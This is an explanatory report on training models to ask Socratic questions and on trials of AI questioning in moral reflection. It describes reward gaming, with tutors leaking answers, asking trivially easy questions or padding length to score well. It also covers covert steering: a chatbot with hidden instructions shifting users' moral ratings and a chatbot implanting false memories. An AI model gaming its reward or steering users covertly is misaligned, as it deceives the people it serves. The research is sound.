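Most training teaches models to answer, so a system prompt that tells a model to question instead works against its habits. Fine-tuning can change the habits themselves. Researchers have made good progress on this since 2023, mainly in maths and programming, where they can check whether the learner reaches the right answer.

### Why models learn to answer

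Developers usually turn a raw language model into an assistant through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Raters see a conversation and some possible next messages and choose the best one, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of message they prefer. Raters don't normally see what happens afterwards. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of such comparisons, raters judged only the last reply in each conversation.

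Questions are at a disadvantage when raters don't see the rest of the conversation. Suppose Ruth tells a model about her promise to Martin. One reply explains in four paragraphs why she should report him. Another asks whether she would be free to tell someone if he had never asked her to promise. A rater can judge the explanation as it stands, but the question is useful only if Ruth answers it and learns something about her rule, which may take several more turns. Without seeing those turns, the rater has to guess whether the question helped. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this is why models so often guess what a user means instead of asking.

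### Copying good questions

The simplest remedy is *supervised fine-tuning*. Developers collect conversations in which a tutor questions well and train the model to reproduce the tutor's side. For each tutor reply, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −(log p(word 1) + log p(word 2) + ...)

Here p is the probability the model gives to each word the tutor wrote, given everything before it. The loss is lowest when the model would have written exactly the same reply, and it does not depend on how the learner responded to that reply.

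Early work consisted largely of collecting conversations. The MathDial dataset (2023) contains conversations between real teachers and language models playing students, and SocraticLM (2024) was trained on 35,000 model-generated maths lessons (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, 2025).

Kopytskyi, Seyedebrahimi and Yang (2026) applied the method to debugging in *SocraticRepair*. They had GPT-5-mini play both student and tutor in conversations about 419 faulty Python programs. The student held up to five misconceptions, and the tutor followed a plan of three to eight things the student needed to understand. Because a student can fix a bug without understanding it, a conversation ended only when the student had shown that it understood each of these things and the program passed its tests. Another model checked every reply. The researchers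 then fine-tuned a small open model on the 1,213 conversations that passed.

They compared it with GPT-4o on 53 new programs, with three simulated students for each.

| | SocraticRepair | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that gave the solution away early | 12.6% | 33.3% |
| Average rounds | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Quality of questions (out of 2) | 1.63 | 1.45 |
| Step-by-step guidance (out of 2) | 1.88 | 1.79 |
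| Technical correctness (out of 2) | 1.79 | 1.86 |
| Response to the student's last message (out of 2) | 1.79 | 1.84 |

The small model asked better questions but made more technical mistakes. It was supposed to write its own teaching plans, but 41 of the 52 it produced contained a technical error, so the quality scores come from conversations that used plans written by GPT-4o. The small model seems to have learned how a Socratic tutor talks much better than it learned what to ask about. GPT-4o dates from 2024, a language model gave the scores, and no real student took part, so the table is weak evidence of how the tutor would do in a classroom today.

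Therapy is closer to moral conversation because the client often has no single right answer to find. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) noticed that therapy chatbots tend to comfort people without asking them much. In *The Art of Socratic Inquiry*, they present the Socratic Inquiry Framework for cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people examine unhelpful beliefs. Their system first chooses what the next reply should do, such as ask a question, reflect a feeling or reassure. It then picks a type of Socratic question, such as asking for a definition or posing a counterfactual, and a small fine-tuned model uses both choices to write the reply.

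The researchers generated candidate training questions by applying templates to existing counselling dialogues. They scored each candidate with a formula that gave 20 percent weight to guidance, 20 percent to empathy and the rest to qualities such as relevance and brevity. They kept 17,981 questions, about a quarter of the candidates. With the planner, the model's score for purposeful questioning rose from 0.56 to 0.97. Eight graduate students and a senior counsellor, who didn't know which system they were rating, gave it 2.79 out of 3 for professionalism and 2.82 for authenticity. DeepSeek R1, a model nearly a hundred times larger, scored 2.84 for professionalism and 2.78 for authenticity with the same planner.

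These results show that fine-tuning and planning can make a model ask far more questions, and that mental health professionals like the questions. But no clients took part, so we don't know whether the questions help. Therapists also try to steer clients away from beliefs they consider distortions. A system that treated Ruth's rule about promises as a distortion would have judged it mistaken before asking her anything.

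### Judging a question by what comes next

Developers can also train on pairs of replies to the same message, one that questions and one that tells. The good and bad replies to Ruth in the discussion of prompts would make one such pair. The usual method, direct preference optimization, minimizes:

loss = −log σ(β × (rise for the preferred reply − rise for the rejected reply))

Each "rise" is the increase in that reply's log-probability since training began, β sets how strongly the difference between the rises counts, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the other. The result of training depends on who chose the preferred reply and how much they could see.

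Zhang, Knox and Choi label a model's responses according to how the next exchange goes. If someone asks who won the last World Cup, a model might name the men's champions or ask which tournament they mean. Each user answers the model's question, sees its next reply and only then says which first response was better. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions. Using simulated users, they improved the accuracy of the final answers by 4 to 5 percent compared with the usual labels.

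*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores a reply by its effect on the rest of the conversation. A second model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The researchers score each continuation on whether the task succeeded, how much the user had to read and write, and how engaging the exchange was. The reply's reward is its expected score over the possible continuations. On document editing, prompting the original model to ask follow-up questions raised a judge's rating of its interactivity from 46 to 62, while the best training raised it to 92. In a study of 201 people writing documents with an AI assistant, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut time spent by 10.4 percent.

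This is some of the best evidence that rewarding whole conversations helps real users. But the model mostly asked clarifying questions to help it do the job better, such as whether the conclusion should keep the tone of the introduction. Ana's questions were meant to help Ruth think, and Ana could have asked them even if she already knew every answer. A model trained to clarify might ask Ruth three sensible questions about the theft and then tell her what to do.

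### Rewarding what the learner can do

In reinforcement learning, the model tries out whole conversations, a rule gives each one a number, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used a second language model as the student. After each maths lesson, the student attempts the problem several times, and judges (also language models) check whether the tutor gave the answer away or was unhelpful. The reward is:

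r = s + (j − 1) × λ

where s is the share of the student's attempts that are correct, j is 1 if every judge accepts the conversation and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. Suppose a tutor who states the answer gets the student to 90 percent, and one who asks questions gets the student to 60 percent.

| | s | j | Reward if λ = 0 | Reward if λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the answer | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15 |
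| Asks questions | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

During training, the tutor holds eight conversations about each problem, and the ones that score above the group's average become more likely. Telling scores higher than questioning when there is no penalty. The two score the same when the penalty, λ, is 0.3, and questioning scores much higher when λ is 0.75.

The researchers trained a small open model on 10,000 problems and tested it on 500 others.

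| Tutor | Rise in student's success (percentage points) | Gave the solution away |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.9 | 36.0% |
| Preference pairs | 16.4 | 35.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

The penalty stopped the tutor from giving answers away, which neither copying good conversations nor learning from pairs had done. Tutors with little or no penalty also asked questions that left the student almost nothing to work out, such as "2+3=?" when only that sum remained. In a moral conversation, the equivalent is a leading question such as "Wouldn't you feel better if you told someone?"

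The student in this test can still see everything the tutor said, which is why telling raises s in the first place. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test. Their student gets a *new* problem of the same kind and sees only its own side of the lesson, with the tutor's words hidden. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

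gain = (after − before) ÷ (1 − before)

A student who succeeds in 4 of 16 attempts before the lesson and 7 of 16 after it has a gain of (0.4375 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.25. If everything the tutor said was correct and it didn't give away the solution, its reward is this gain minus a deduction for wordiness. Otherwise, it gets a fixed penalty.

The new test alone wasn't enough. When the researchers trained a small tutor without the two conditions, it gave away the solution in 61 percent of lessons, compared with 31 percent with them, yet its students' gains were almost the same (0.23 and 0.25). Giving away the solution no longer helped, but it didn't hurt either, so training didn't eliminate it. The researchers tried each version only once, so the exact figures could easily change. How often a tutor is found to give away the solution also depends heavily on the judge and the set-up. In these tests,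 Dinucu-Jianu's tutor did so in 83 percent of lessons, far more than in most of its own developers' tests.

The trained tutor developed habits that its reward did not explicitly target. Requests for justification rose from 9 to 22 percent of its moves, and guiding questions from 23 to 41 percent. But it stopped setting independent work, because the benefits of that work come after the lesson and the reward didn't count them. The same could happen to a moral questioner. If the reward is given at the end of the conversation, training would not reward the model for leaving Ruth to think on her own for a week.

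Neither group tested its tutor on real students, and the choice of simulated student matters. *StudentSim* (2026) trained a model to imitate chess learners and used that model to reward a chess tutor. In blind ratings, competitive players preferred this tutor's guidance to that of one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student.

### Ruth has no answer key

All these tutoring rewards require someone to know what the learner should end up with. *CollabLLM* also compares the finished work with a reference solution. An open moral question has no agreed solution.

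A developer could choose a verdict to reward. If the reward were 1 when Ruth decides to report Martin and 0 when she doesn't, the model would learn to lead people to that verdict. The penalty for giving answers away would make this worse, because the highest-scoring model would get Ruth to report him without ever saying that she should.

Nobody seems to have published a model fine-tuned for moral questioning and tested on real users. The nearest work trains a model to argue about morality rather than ask questions about it. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) takes 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and uses a logic program to check that the character in each could fulfil either of two duties but not both. This confirms that the duties conflict but doesn't establish which matters more.

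The researchers had no right answers to train the model on, so they rewarded good arguments. For each dilemma, a small Google model wrote eight arguments from an assigned moral theory, compared every pair itself, and learned from the winners. The model already had some ability to judge arguments before training. When it gave a stable verdict, its choices between human-written arguments matched human preferences 78.5 percent of the time.

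| On new moral questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Took the narrator's side, whichever side that was | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picked the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and used "must" and "should" much more often, but its judgment didn't improve. A fable's moral is a crude test of moral judgment, and the researchers trained only one small model. Still, the result is a useful warning for anyone designing a moral questioner, because a developer who measured only the first row would have thought the training had worked.

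### What could stand in for the answer?

Rewarding consistency can penalize good Socratic questioning, even though it seems the most Socratic reward. A judge could list the user's claims at the end of the conversation and take off marks for every contradiction. Ruth arrived with one simple rule and no visible contradictions, and left knowing that four of her beliefs couldn't all be true, so Ana would have scored worse than someone who made small talk. A model could raise its score by never mentioning the clerk, by steering Ruth toward claims too vague to conflict ("it depends on the situation"), or by persuading her of the consistent view that friends come first whatever happens to anybody else. The reward would have to count contradictions that the user *found*, but a model could then earn marks by creating them with ambiguous questions.

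Developers could instead reward the model for how many considerations the user takes into account. This would reward bringing up the clerk and the patients, but it would also reward asking in turn about the law, Martin's family, the donors and Ruth's job. Ruth would mention each one, and the score would go up whether or not she had weighed any of them. Gasser's trial in Swiss schools found a similar gap between giving reasons and weighing them. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a separate consideration. If "he's my friend" counts once and harm to patients, donors and staff counts three times, the reward favours reporting Martin.

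The user's later endorsement seems better than either of these. A month afterwards, the developer could ask Ruth whether she stands by her decision and whether the conversation helped her reach it. This respects her judgment, and a model can't easily secure her endorsement with an impressive last message. But people can endorse a view because someone talked them into it. If lasting agreement were the reward, both models in Lyu's experiment would have done well, even though they pushed people toward opposing moral theories. Flattery would probably do well too, given how much Cheng's participants trusted the models that took their side, and the safest strategy might be to help people feel good about whatever they had already decided.

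Later judgments are also noisy. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies, then repeated the comparisons three days later without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same reply 73.9 percent of the time when they had first found it much better, and 58.6 percent when they had first found it slightly better. The replies weren't about morality and ten people is very few, but a developer who waited a month for each of Ruth's answers would want more reliable ones.

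The remaining option is to train on scores from raters who read the whole conversation. They can recognize a leading question and reward good questioning even if it ends in perplexity. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a maths tutor this way in *PEARL*, using a language model to score each lesson on eight qualities, including Socratic guidance and emotional support. The scoring model agreed with experienced teachers on 82 percent of pairs, but on only 69 percent of the close ones. Teachers also preferred the trained tutor to the original model.

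Before the researchers added a penalty for length, reinforcement learning raised the average score from 81.5 to 88.6 but also lengthened the lessons from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. With the penalty and some other changes to the reward, the final version scored 92.9 in 6.9 rounds, so most of the extra length had not helped the student. A judge of moral conversations might similarly reward length, warmth or a thoughtful tone. Raters also have moral views, and may think the questioning was deeper when Ruth ends up agreeing with them. Developers could reduce this bias by hiding her final decision, but raters could often guess it from her answers.

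A more modest plan would be to drop the reward for the outcome and only penalize faults that raters can recognize without knowing the right verdict, such as leading questions, flattery, repetition and disguised advice. The maths results suggest that such penalties work but aren't enough. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues removed the student's success from a strict version of the reward, the tutor gave the solution away in only 3.4 percent of lessons, but its students improved by just 7.6 points, less than they had with the untrained model. A moral questioner trained only to avoid faults could likewise get full marks for empty questions such as "What do you think?"

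The most promising replacement is probably a moral version of the test that Macina and colleagues used. After the conversation, the user would work through a new dilemma without the model's help, and raters would score how well the user weighed both sides, whatever their verdict. Lind's competence test has a similar aim. A model could still learn to coach people for the test, for instance by teaching them which phrases sound principled, so developers would have to keep changing the dilemmas and the scoring.

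They would also need real people. A simulated maths student makes genuine mistakes that a tutor can help it correct, but a language model playing Ruth can already recite arguments for both sides and doesn't risk losing a friend. Macina and colleagues used 8,671 pairs of problems, and their simulated student took the new test 16 times after each lesson. Finding enough people willing to discuss a real moral problem and then take a test on another would be slow and expensive, though a company with millions of users could probably do it.

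## Does questioning by a model improve users' moral reflection?

Several thousand people have taken part in studies of models that question their users, but nobody seems to have published the ideal trial. That trial would give everyone the same moral problem, have a model question half of them and advise the other half, and then compare how well the two groups handled a new problem without the model. The nearest studies either measure something other than moral reasoning or compare questions with something other than advice.

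### Two minutes on guns and abortion

The Stanford working paper *Beyond argumentation* reports the largest trial, which consisted of two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants. The topics were political but had a large moral element. The first experiment was about whether people with mental illnesses should be able to buy guns, and the second covered abortion, handguns and whether voters should have to show identification.

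Both ran on deliberation.io, a platform for public debate. Its Socratic module writes a series of questions to help people reflect on their opinions (Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, *DELIBERATION.IO*). Under the registered plan, *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025), the model should mostly ask open questions about the participant's own argument and give no answers or opinions. The researchers expected the conversation to take about two minutes.

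The plan for the first experiment had four comparison groups:

- One group wrote four or five sentences supporting their own view, without AI.
- Another talked to a model about their feelings on the issue and how to manage them.
- A third had a model correct the grammar and style of their argument.
- The last waited two minutes for a page to load.

People with extreme views on guns moved toward the middle more after the Socratic dialogue than after writing, talking about their feelings or getting help with grammar. This is an unusually good set of comparisons. The writing group also stopped to think and the grammar group also used a chatbot, so neither of those was enough to produce the same change.

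The second experiment compared the dialogue only with grammar correction. People with extreme views again became more moderate, most of all on abortion, where the two parties' supporters had agreed most to begin with. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. But correcting grammar doesn't make anyone think further about the issue, so these results could come from the extra thinking rather than the questions.

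A month later, some of the changes had lasted and others hadn't. People's views on issues they hadn't discussed had barely moved.

The first experiment was designed for 1,500 people, enough to detect a difference of about 6 to 10 percentage points in the share who compromised. A smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The registry dates the plan to 26 February 2025 and the start of the experiment to 6 February, so the researchers may have filed the plan after they began collecting data. Dates in registries are sometimes estimates, though.

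In July 2025, Washington, D.C. became the first American city to adopt the platform, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

### Is a moderate view a better one?

The researchers originally hoped to improve people's arguments. The first outcome in their plan was a thoughtfulness score from 0 to 6, based on how clear, coherent and deep each person's main comment was. But when they analysed the conversations, they found that people had become more moderate by considering other perspectives more, not by arguing better. They may have missed a small improvement in the arguments, because the first experiment could not detect differences smaller than roughly 0.3 to 0.55 points.

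*Beyond argumentation* presents this result as a challenge to the standard theory of public deliberation, in which better arguments change people's minds. The result fits Haidt's account of moral judgment quite well, since imagining the situation of someone on the other side can trigger a new intuition without a better argument.

The finding is encouraging because considering other perspectives is part of moral reflection, but people will usually say something about the other side when a model asks them to. MAIKE's pupils likewise talked more about their ideas when the chatbot asked about them, but their essays were no more likely to improve. Stronger evidence would be people raising other perspectives later without being asked.

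Moderation is a poor measure of reflection. The experiments recorded opinions on a slider from −5 to +5. Ruth would have started at +5 on the claim that people must always keep promises to friends, and Ana's questions might have brought her down to +1. Ruth had reflected, but the same score would go to someone who moved just as far because they couldn't think of a reason on the spot or wanted to seem reasonable.

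Reflection can also lead people to less moderate views, as it may have done for the eleventh-graders who changed their minds about torture. A researcher looking for moderation would have counted that lesson as a failure.

The people whose views changed most in the Stanford experiments had been unsure of those views, tended to follow cues from political leaders, and seldom talked to supporters of the other party. They may have had the most to gain from thinking about the other side, or they may just have been the easiest to influence. Participants felt equally in control whichever version they used, but easily influenced people may feel in control too.

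The lack of change on other issues is more informative, because it suggests that people reconsidered one opinion without getting better at reflection in general. Someone who had learned to reflect better should have done so on the next question too. But it would be surprising if anyone learned that in two minutes, so the experiments don't show that longer questioning would fail.

Models can also make people more moderate by arguing with them. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 American adults, who knew they were talking to an AI. The chatbot argued against each person's most extreme political view, on subjects such as gun regulation and aid to Ukraine. One version was firm and direct. Another made similar arguments but acknowledged the person's view, hedged its claims and asked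 questions. A control group had a pleasant chat about a non-political topic.

People who talked to a chatbot that argued with them ended up with less extreme views than the control group. People who talked to the version that listened and asked questions also felt warmer toward their political opponents, were more willing to talk to people who disagreed with them, and showed more *intellectual humility*, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong.

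This doesn't show that the questions made the difference, because the model was also more polite. The first experiment included a third version that was polite and open but didn't use active listening techniques such as asking questions. Hruschka and Appel saw no difference between the two polite versions and dropped the simpler one from the second experiment. People may therefore have been responding mostly to the chatbot's politeness and openness.

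### A hidden teammate

In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2026) looked directly at whether people gave better reasons, which opinion sliders can't show. They asked 217 university students how to program a self-driving car that must either swerve and sacrifice its passenger or stay on course and hit ten pedestrians. The students could also have the car choose at random. They answered alone, discussed the problem in groups of three for ten minutes, then answered alone again.

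In 31 groups, all three members were human. In the others, one member was a GPT-5 agent posing as a student. The agent was supportive in 29 groups, with a warm tone and a preference for consensus, and contrarian in 33, where it questioned people's ideas and introduced alternatives. Only about a quarter of the students with an AI teammate identified it.

Jin and colleagues calculated the share of each student's claims that came with a reason or a qualification. "The car should swerve because the passenger chose to get in" and "the car should swerve unless there's a child inside" would both count, but "the car should swerve" alone would not.

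| Group | Claims with a reason or qualification | Estimated chance of changing one's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 0.76 | 17% |
| Contrarian AI | 0.77 | 30% |
| Supportive AI | 0.86 | 21% |

The supportive agent raised the share by about ten percentage points (plausible range 1 to 18). The contrarian agent, which behaved more like Socrates, made almost no difference. Neither agent reliably affected whether students changed their choice. The true figure behind the table's seemingly high 30 percent could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 51 percent.

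This fits the evidence on encouraging parents and Swartzendruber's explanation of why his nervous groups gained so little. Students may explain themselves more fully when they aren't defending themselves.

The contrarian agent put forward its own views, so it was not a pure Socratic questioner. It also had ten minutes with two people, who could ignore it and talk to each other. The measure excluded questions, so a student who met a challenge with a good question got no credit for it. The students were already supporting three quarters of their claims, which left limited room for improvement.

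Jin and colleagues say the contrarian agent had a different benefit: it broadened the moral considerations that students raised. This seems generous. The clearest difference was in words about care and harm, which made up 8.3 percent of students' words with the contrarian agent and 7.8 percent without an AI. Care was already by far the most common moral theme in every group, so more of it hardly makes the discussion broader.

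The supportive agent's benefit may not have lasted until the end of the session. A few minutes after the conversation, students wrote down their reasons alone, and the researchers scored how many kinds of moral consideration they used and how far apart these were in meaning. Neither AI made a reliable difference in either score. Students can evidently give more reasons in a conversation without then writing a richer justification.

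### Designing a camera for the eye

In the self-driving car experiment, groups had at most one AI member and no leader. *Ethics Training Agents* (September 2026) tested a much more organized discussion with 45 science and engineering undergraduates in South Korea. Each group had three students and three AI participants, all running on GPT-4o. One AI participant stressed care for overlooked people, another stressed duties and worst cases, and the third stressed practical solutions. A fourth agent chaired the discussion. The students knew which participants were AI.

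The participants played engineers designing a contact lens that records everything its wearer sees, an idea from the television series *Black Mirror*. Over about an hour, they listed the people the lens would affect, wrote imaginary reviews from their points of view, picked out the main problems and proposed solutions. After a burst of quick ideas, most stages alternated between explaining opinions and asking questions about them.

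Students rated their own ethical awareness and their ability to reason about consequences before and after the exercise. Their ratings rose by 1.43 and 1.28 standard deviations, respectively, more than three times the average gain from dilemma discussion with human teachers. That comparison makes the gains look far too large, because the older studies tested which reasons people recognized as good, while these students rated their agreement with statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions". They had also just spent an hour identifying consequences, and the study had no comparison group.

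The interviews are more useful than the scores. One student had listed "data manager" as a person the lens would affect, without thinking much about it. When an AI participant asked what he meant, he explained that a data manager with unauthorized access might misuse people's private recordings. Another student in the group said she would have let the phrase pass because it seemed too obvious to ask about. This is a small example of successful Socratic questioning by a machine, which asked the kind of clarifying question that people tend to be too polite to ask.

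The agents were much worse at challenging anyone. Students said the agents accepted nearly every point and rarely explained why they held their own views. One student described hearing an agent's idea, thinking "oh, okay", and moving on. Students rated their human classmates above all three agents for contributing to the discussion, offering distinct perspectives and influencing their thinking. Several thought the lack of challenge was a missed opportunity, since an objection from an AI would have hurt less than one from a classmate.

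In one interview, a student said they found themselves looking for solutions that the care-minded agent would accept, even though nobody had asked them to. This is only one remark, but if the student also did this after the session, it would be a good sign of reflection, because they would be challenging their own ideas without help.

### A lesson in humility

To reflect well, people have to be willing to revise what they think. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, tried to increase that willingness with a chatbot. They randomly assigned 400 people to a conversation about intellectual humility or an equally long one about an unrelated topic.

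The first conversation began with an explanation of three parts of humility: knowing the limits of your knowledge, being open to opposing views, and changing your mind when the evidence changes. The model then had people apply these ideas to situations, judge examples, and come up with some from their own lives. At each stage it gave brief guidance and asked Socratic questions about what the person had said.

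Everyone completed a six-item questionnaire about their own humility before and after. On its seven-point scale, scores rose by 0.26 in the humility group and 0.07 in the control group. The difference of 0.19 was the same two weeks later, when 346 of the 400 participants answered again. The standardized effect was 0.46 at first and 0.41 at the follow-up.

The gain in humility lasted two weeks, which is impressive given that a five-week philosophy course and a week-long philosophy camp, both cited by Mahjabin and Baten, had failed to raise humility. But most people changed very little. Only 14.5 percent improved by more than the questionnaire's margin of error, compared with 4.5 percent of the control group.

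The larger problem is that the chatbot taught people what humility is and why it matters, then asked how humble they were. Some may have learned which answers sound humble. A better test would be to show people strong evidence against something they believe and see whether they change their minds. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the lesson. A comparison group that read the same lesson without any questions would have helped.

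The conversations also did not have to be about moral beliefs. Someone may become more willing to admit mistakes about history or cooking but remain quite certain about abortion.

### Questions, advice or both?

The closest comparison between asking and advising comes from *Thinking Assistants* (Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni, 2023), which asked 80 people whether professional success or work-life balance mattered more to them for the next five years. This personal choice is close to a moral dilemma, since it depends on the person's values and has no answer that a researcher can look up.

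One group wrote about the choice in a blank text box. Another talked to a chatbot that only asked questions, such as what they valued most in life. The third group's chatbot gave advice, typically in a long list, and the fourth group's both asked questions and gave advice. For instance, it might point out that people often have to give something up in the short term, then ask which parts of life the user would refuse to compromise on.

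Two raters, who didn't know which group was which, counted the reasons and strategies each person discussed. People who got both questions and information discussed significantly more of these than each of the other three groups. They also told the chatbot more about themselves than people who got only advice. Questions alone produced no detectable improvement over advice or the blank box.

Users of the chatbot that only asked questions complained that its questions were hard to answer and "weren't really going anywhere". Eight of the 20 people who got only advice complained that the messages were too long, and one wished the chatbot had challenged their thinking.

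With about 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from questions alone. Scores also rose with the number of reasons people gave, and a strategy counted even if the person never used it. A chatbot that supplies ideas could therefore raise their scores by giving them more to mention. But the chatbot that only advised also supplied plenty of ideas, and its users did no better than people writing alone, so combining questions with advice seems to have helped.

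This result fits Rest's view that people need to hear better arguments as well as find faults in their own. The parents Walker found most effective also helped their children do both. A Socratic assistant that refuses to say anything substantive can't offer better arguments, which may make its questioning less effective.

Participants couldn't tell which chatbot had helped them. Their ratings of how deeply they had thought and how many new insights they had gained were about the same in all four groups, despite the large difference in the reasons they gave.

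Degen (2026), a later study of the Socratic tutor for research questions described earlier, found the reverse. Students who used the tutor reported more reflection, independent thinking and critical engagement. But when two independent raters scored the students' research questions, the Socratic group's were not detectably better than the comparison group's.

People in one study reasoned better without noticing, while people in the other thought they had improved but their work didn't show it. Self-ratings are therefore weak evidence of better reflection. This is a particular problem for the main results of *Ethics Training Agents* and of Mahjabin and Baten, which rely on self-ratings.

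### Spotting a bad argument

The idea of replacing an AI's explanations with questions predates most of these trials by a few years. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people whether the reasoning in socially divisive statements was logically valid. One group got no help, another got explanations from an AI that was always right, and a third got the same kind of information as questions.

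In an invented example, the statement is "My cousin moved here and took a job, so immigrants are taking everyone's jobs." The explanation would be that one case doesn't support a claim about everyone. The question would be, "If one person took a job, does it follow that everyone's job is at risk?" With the question, the reader gets the same hint but has to draw the conclusion.

People who got questions were better at spotting flawed statements than people who got explanations or no help. According to an MIT Media Lab account of the project, they were also more eager to check the information against other sources. This was early evidence that the form of an AI's help matters as well as its content. It is still the cleanest comparison of questions with explanations, because both groups got much the same information.

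But the improvement was in spotting *flawed* statements. A question like the one about the cousin suggests that something is wrong, and a person who learns to hear every question that way will reject sound arguments too. The AI also had the right answer each time, so its questions were guided. Guided questions suit logic much better than Ruth's promise, where no one can tell the AI in advance which of her beliefs is mistaken.

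People can also recognize that an argument is bad without giving up its conclusion. Someone could accept that the cousin's case proves nothing about immigration and still oppose immigration for other, possibly good, reasons. Danry and colleagues tested how well people spot bad arguments, which is a useful part of moral reasoning, but a person can be good at this and still never question their own side.

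### Where the money went

Very few of these studies looked at what people did afterwards. The donations in the Stanford experiments come closest to measuring this. The plan included a measure of whether people were willing to donate to a non-profit organization, and after the Socratic dialogue people with extreme views gave more across party lines. Donating is a bigger commitment than moving a slider, so this suggests that at least some of them meant what they said. The paper also counts endorsing fewer extreme comments as behaviour, but that is closer to a second measure of opinion.

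Talking with a model doesn't always change people's decisions about donating. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants made a decision about donating real money, either after discussing it in a live text chat with a chatbot or another person, or without advice. People preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed what they did.

The two studies don't show that questions affect behaviour while advice doesn't, because they asked about different things. One was about how generous to be, and the other was partly about which side to help. Someone may become willing to support a cause they used to reject without becoming any more generous. Schwitzgebel's students also ate less meat after a class that gave them an argument, so advice and arguments can change behaviour.

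A change in moral ratings is even weaker evidence of better reflection. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a chatbot that ended each round with a question but had hidden instructions to guide people's ratings in a set direction. The ratings moved in that direction, so a conversation full of questions can change people's judgments even when its aim isn't reflection.

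### The trials side by side

The last column of the table gives the kind of outcome each study measured. "Self-rated" means that people assessed themselves.

| Study | Who asked | Compared with | What the researchers found | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond argumentation*, guns | A model | Writing alone, or AI help with feelings or grammar | Extreme views became more moderate | Moral judgment |
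| *Beyond argumentation*, abortion, handguns and voter ID | A model | AI help with grammar | Extreme views became more moderate, and donations across party lines rose | Moral judgment and behaviour |
| *Beyond argumentation*, analysis of conversations | A model | | People considered other perspectives more but didn't argue better | Reflection and reasoning |
| Jin and colleagues | A hidden AI teammate, contrarian or supportive | Groups without AI | Supportive AI raised the share of claims with reasons or qualifications, and contrarian AI didn't | Moral reasoning |
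| Jin and colleagues, choices | The same teammates | Groups without AI | No reliable difference | Moral judgment |
| *Ethics Training Agents* | AI participants and other students | No comparison group | Awareness of ethical issues and reasoning about consequences rose | Moral reasoning, self-rated |
| Hruschka and Appel | A model that also argued and listened | A blunt model, or a non-political chat | Both arguing models moderated views, and the one that listened also increased humility | Judgment and reflection |
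| Mahjabin and Baten | A model that also taught | An unrelated chat | Humility rose and stayed up for two weeks | Reflection, self-rated |
| Park and colleagues | A model, with or without information | Advice, or writing alone | People gave more reasons only when questions came with information | Reasoning about a personal choice |
| Danry and colleagues | An AI that knew the answer | Explanations, or no help | People spotted more flawed statements | Logical reasoning |
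| Degen | A model acting as tutor | A comparison group | Students reported more reflection, but their research questions were no better | Reflection, self-rated, and quality of work |
| *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* | Nobody, since the model and the human gave advice | No advice | Donations didn't change | Behaviour |

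## Can a questioning model steer people without their noticing?

Most people can tell that "Wouldn't you feel better if you told someone?" is a leading question. They are less likely to notice bias when every question is reasonable but the questioner has left others out. A model could leave questions out deliberately, because of hidden instructions, or by accident.

### How a question carries a view

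A question can presuppose something. If someone asks Ruth when she will give Martin a chance to confess and she names a date, she accepts that he should have that chance. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, trace this to the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that people should only say things they have evidence for. When a judge asks Maxwell why he assaulted his teacher, most people conclude that Maxwell did it.

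False presuppositions can even change what people remember. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), a chatbot interviewed witnesses to a robbery. It asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store where the robbers "dropped off the car", which falsely presupposes that they came by car. False memories made up 36.4 percent of responses with this chatbot and 21.6 percent with a survey that also used misleading questions. The chatbot also told witnesses that their wrong answers were correct, so its questions were not the only cause of the false memories.

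Questions also direct attention. Someone who has just answered three questions about hospice patients will be thinking about patients, and may not think of anything the questioner left out. The point at which the questions stop matters too. Ruth was most certain that she would have to speak up when she imagined an innocent clerk taking the blame. If Ana had asked for a decision then, Ruth might well have decided to report Martin.

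Here are two invented sets of questions for Ruth:

| Toward reporting Martin | Toward keeping quiet |
|---|---|
| Who was the money for? | What made him choose you to tell? |
| What might the hospice have done with it? | What has he done for you over the years? |
| Who else knows it's missing? | What did he think would happen once you'd promised? |
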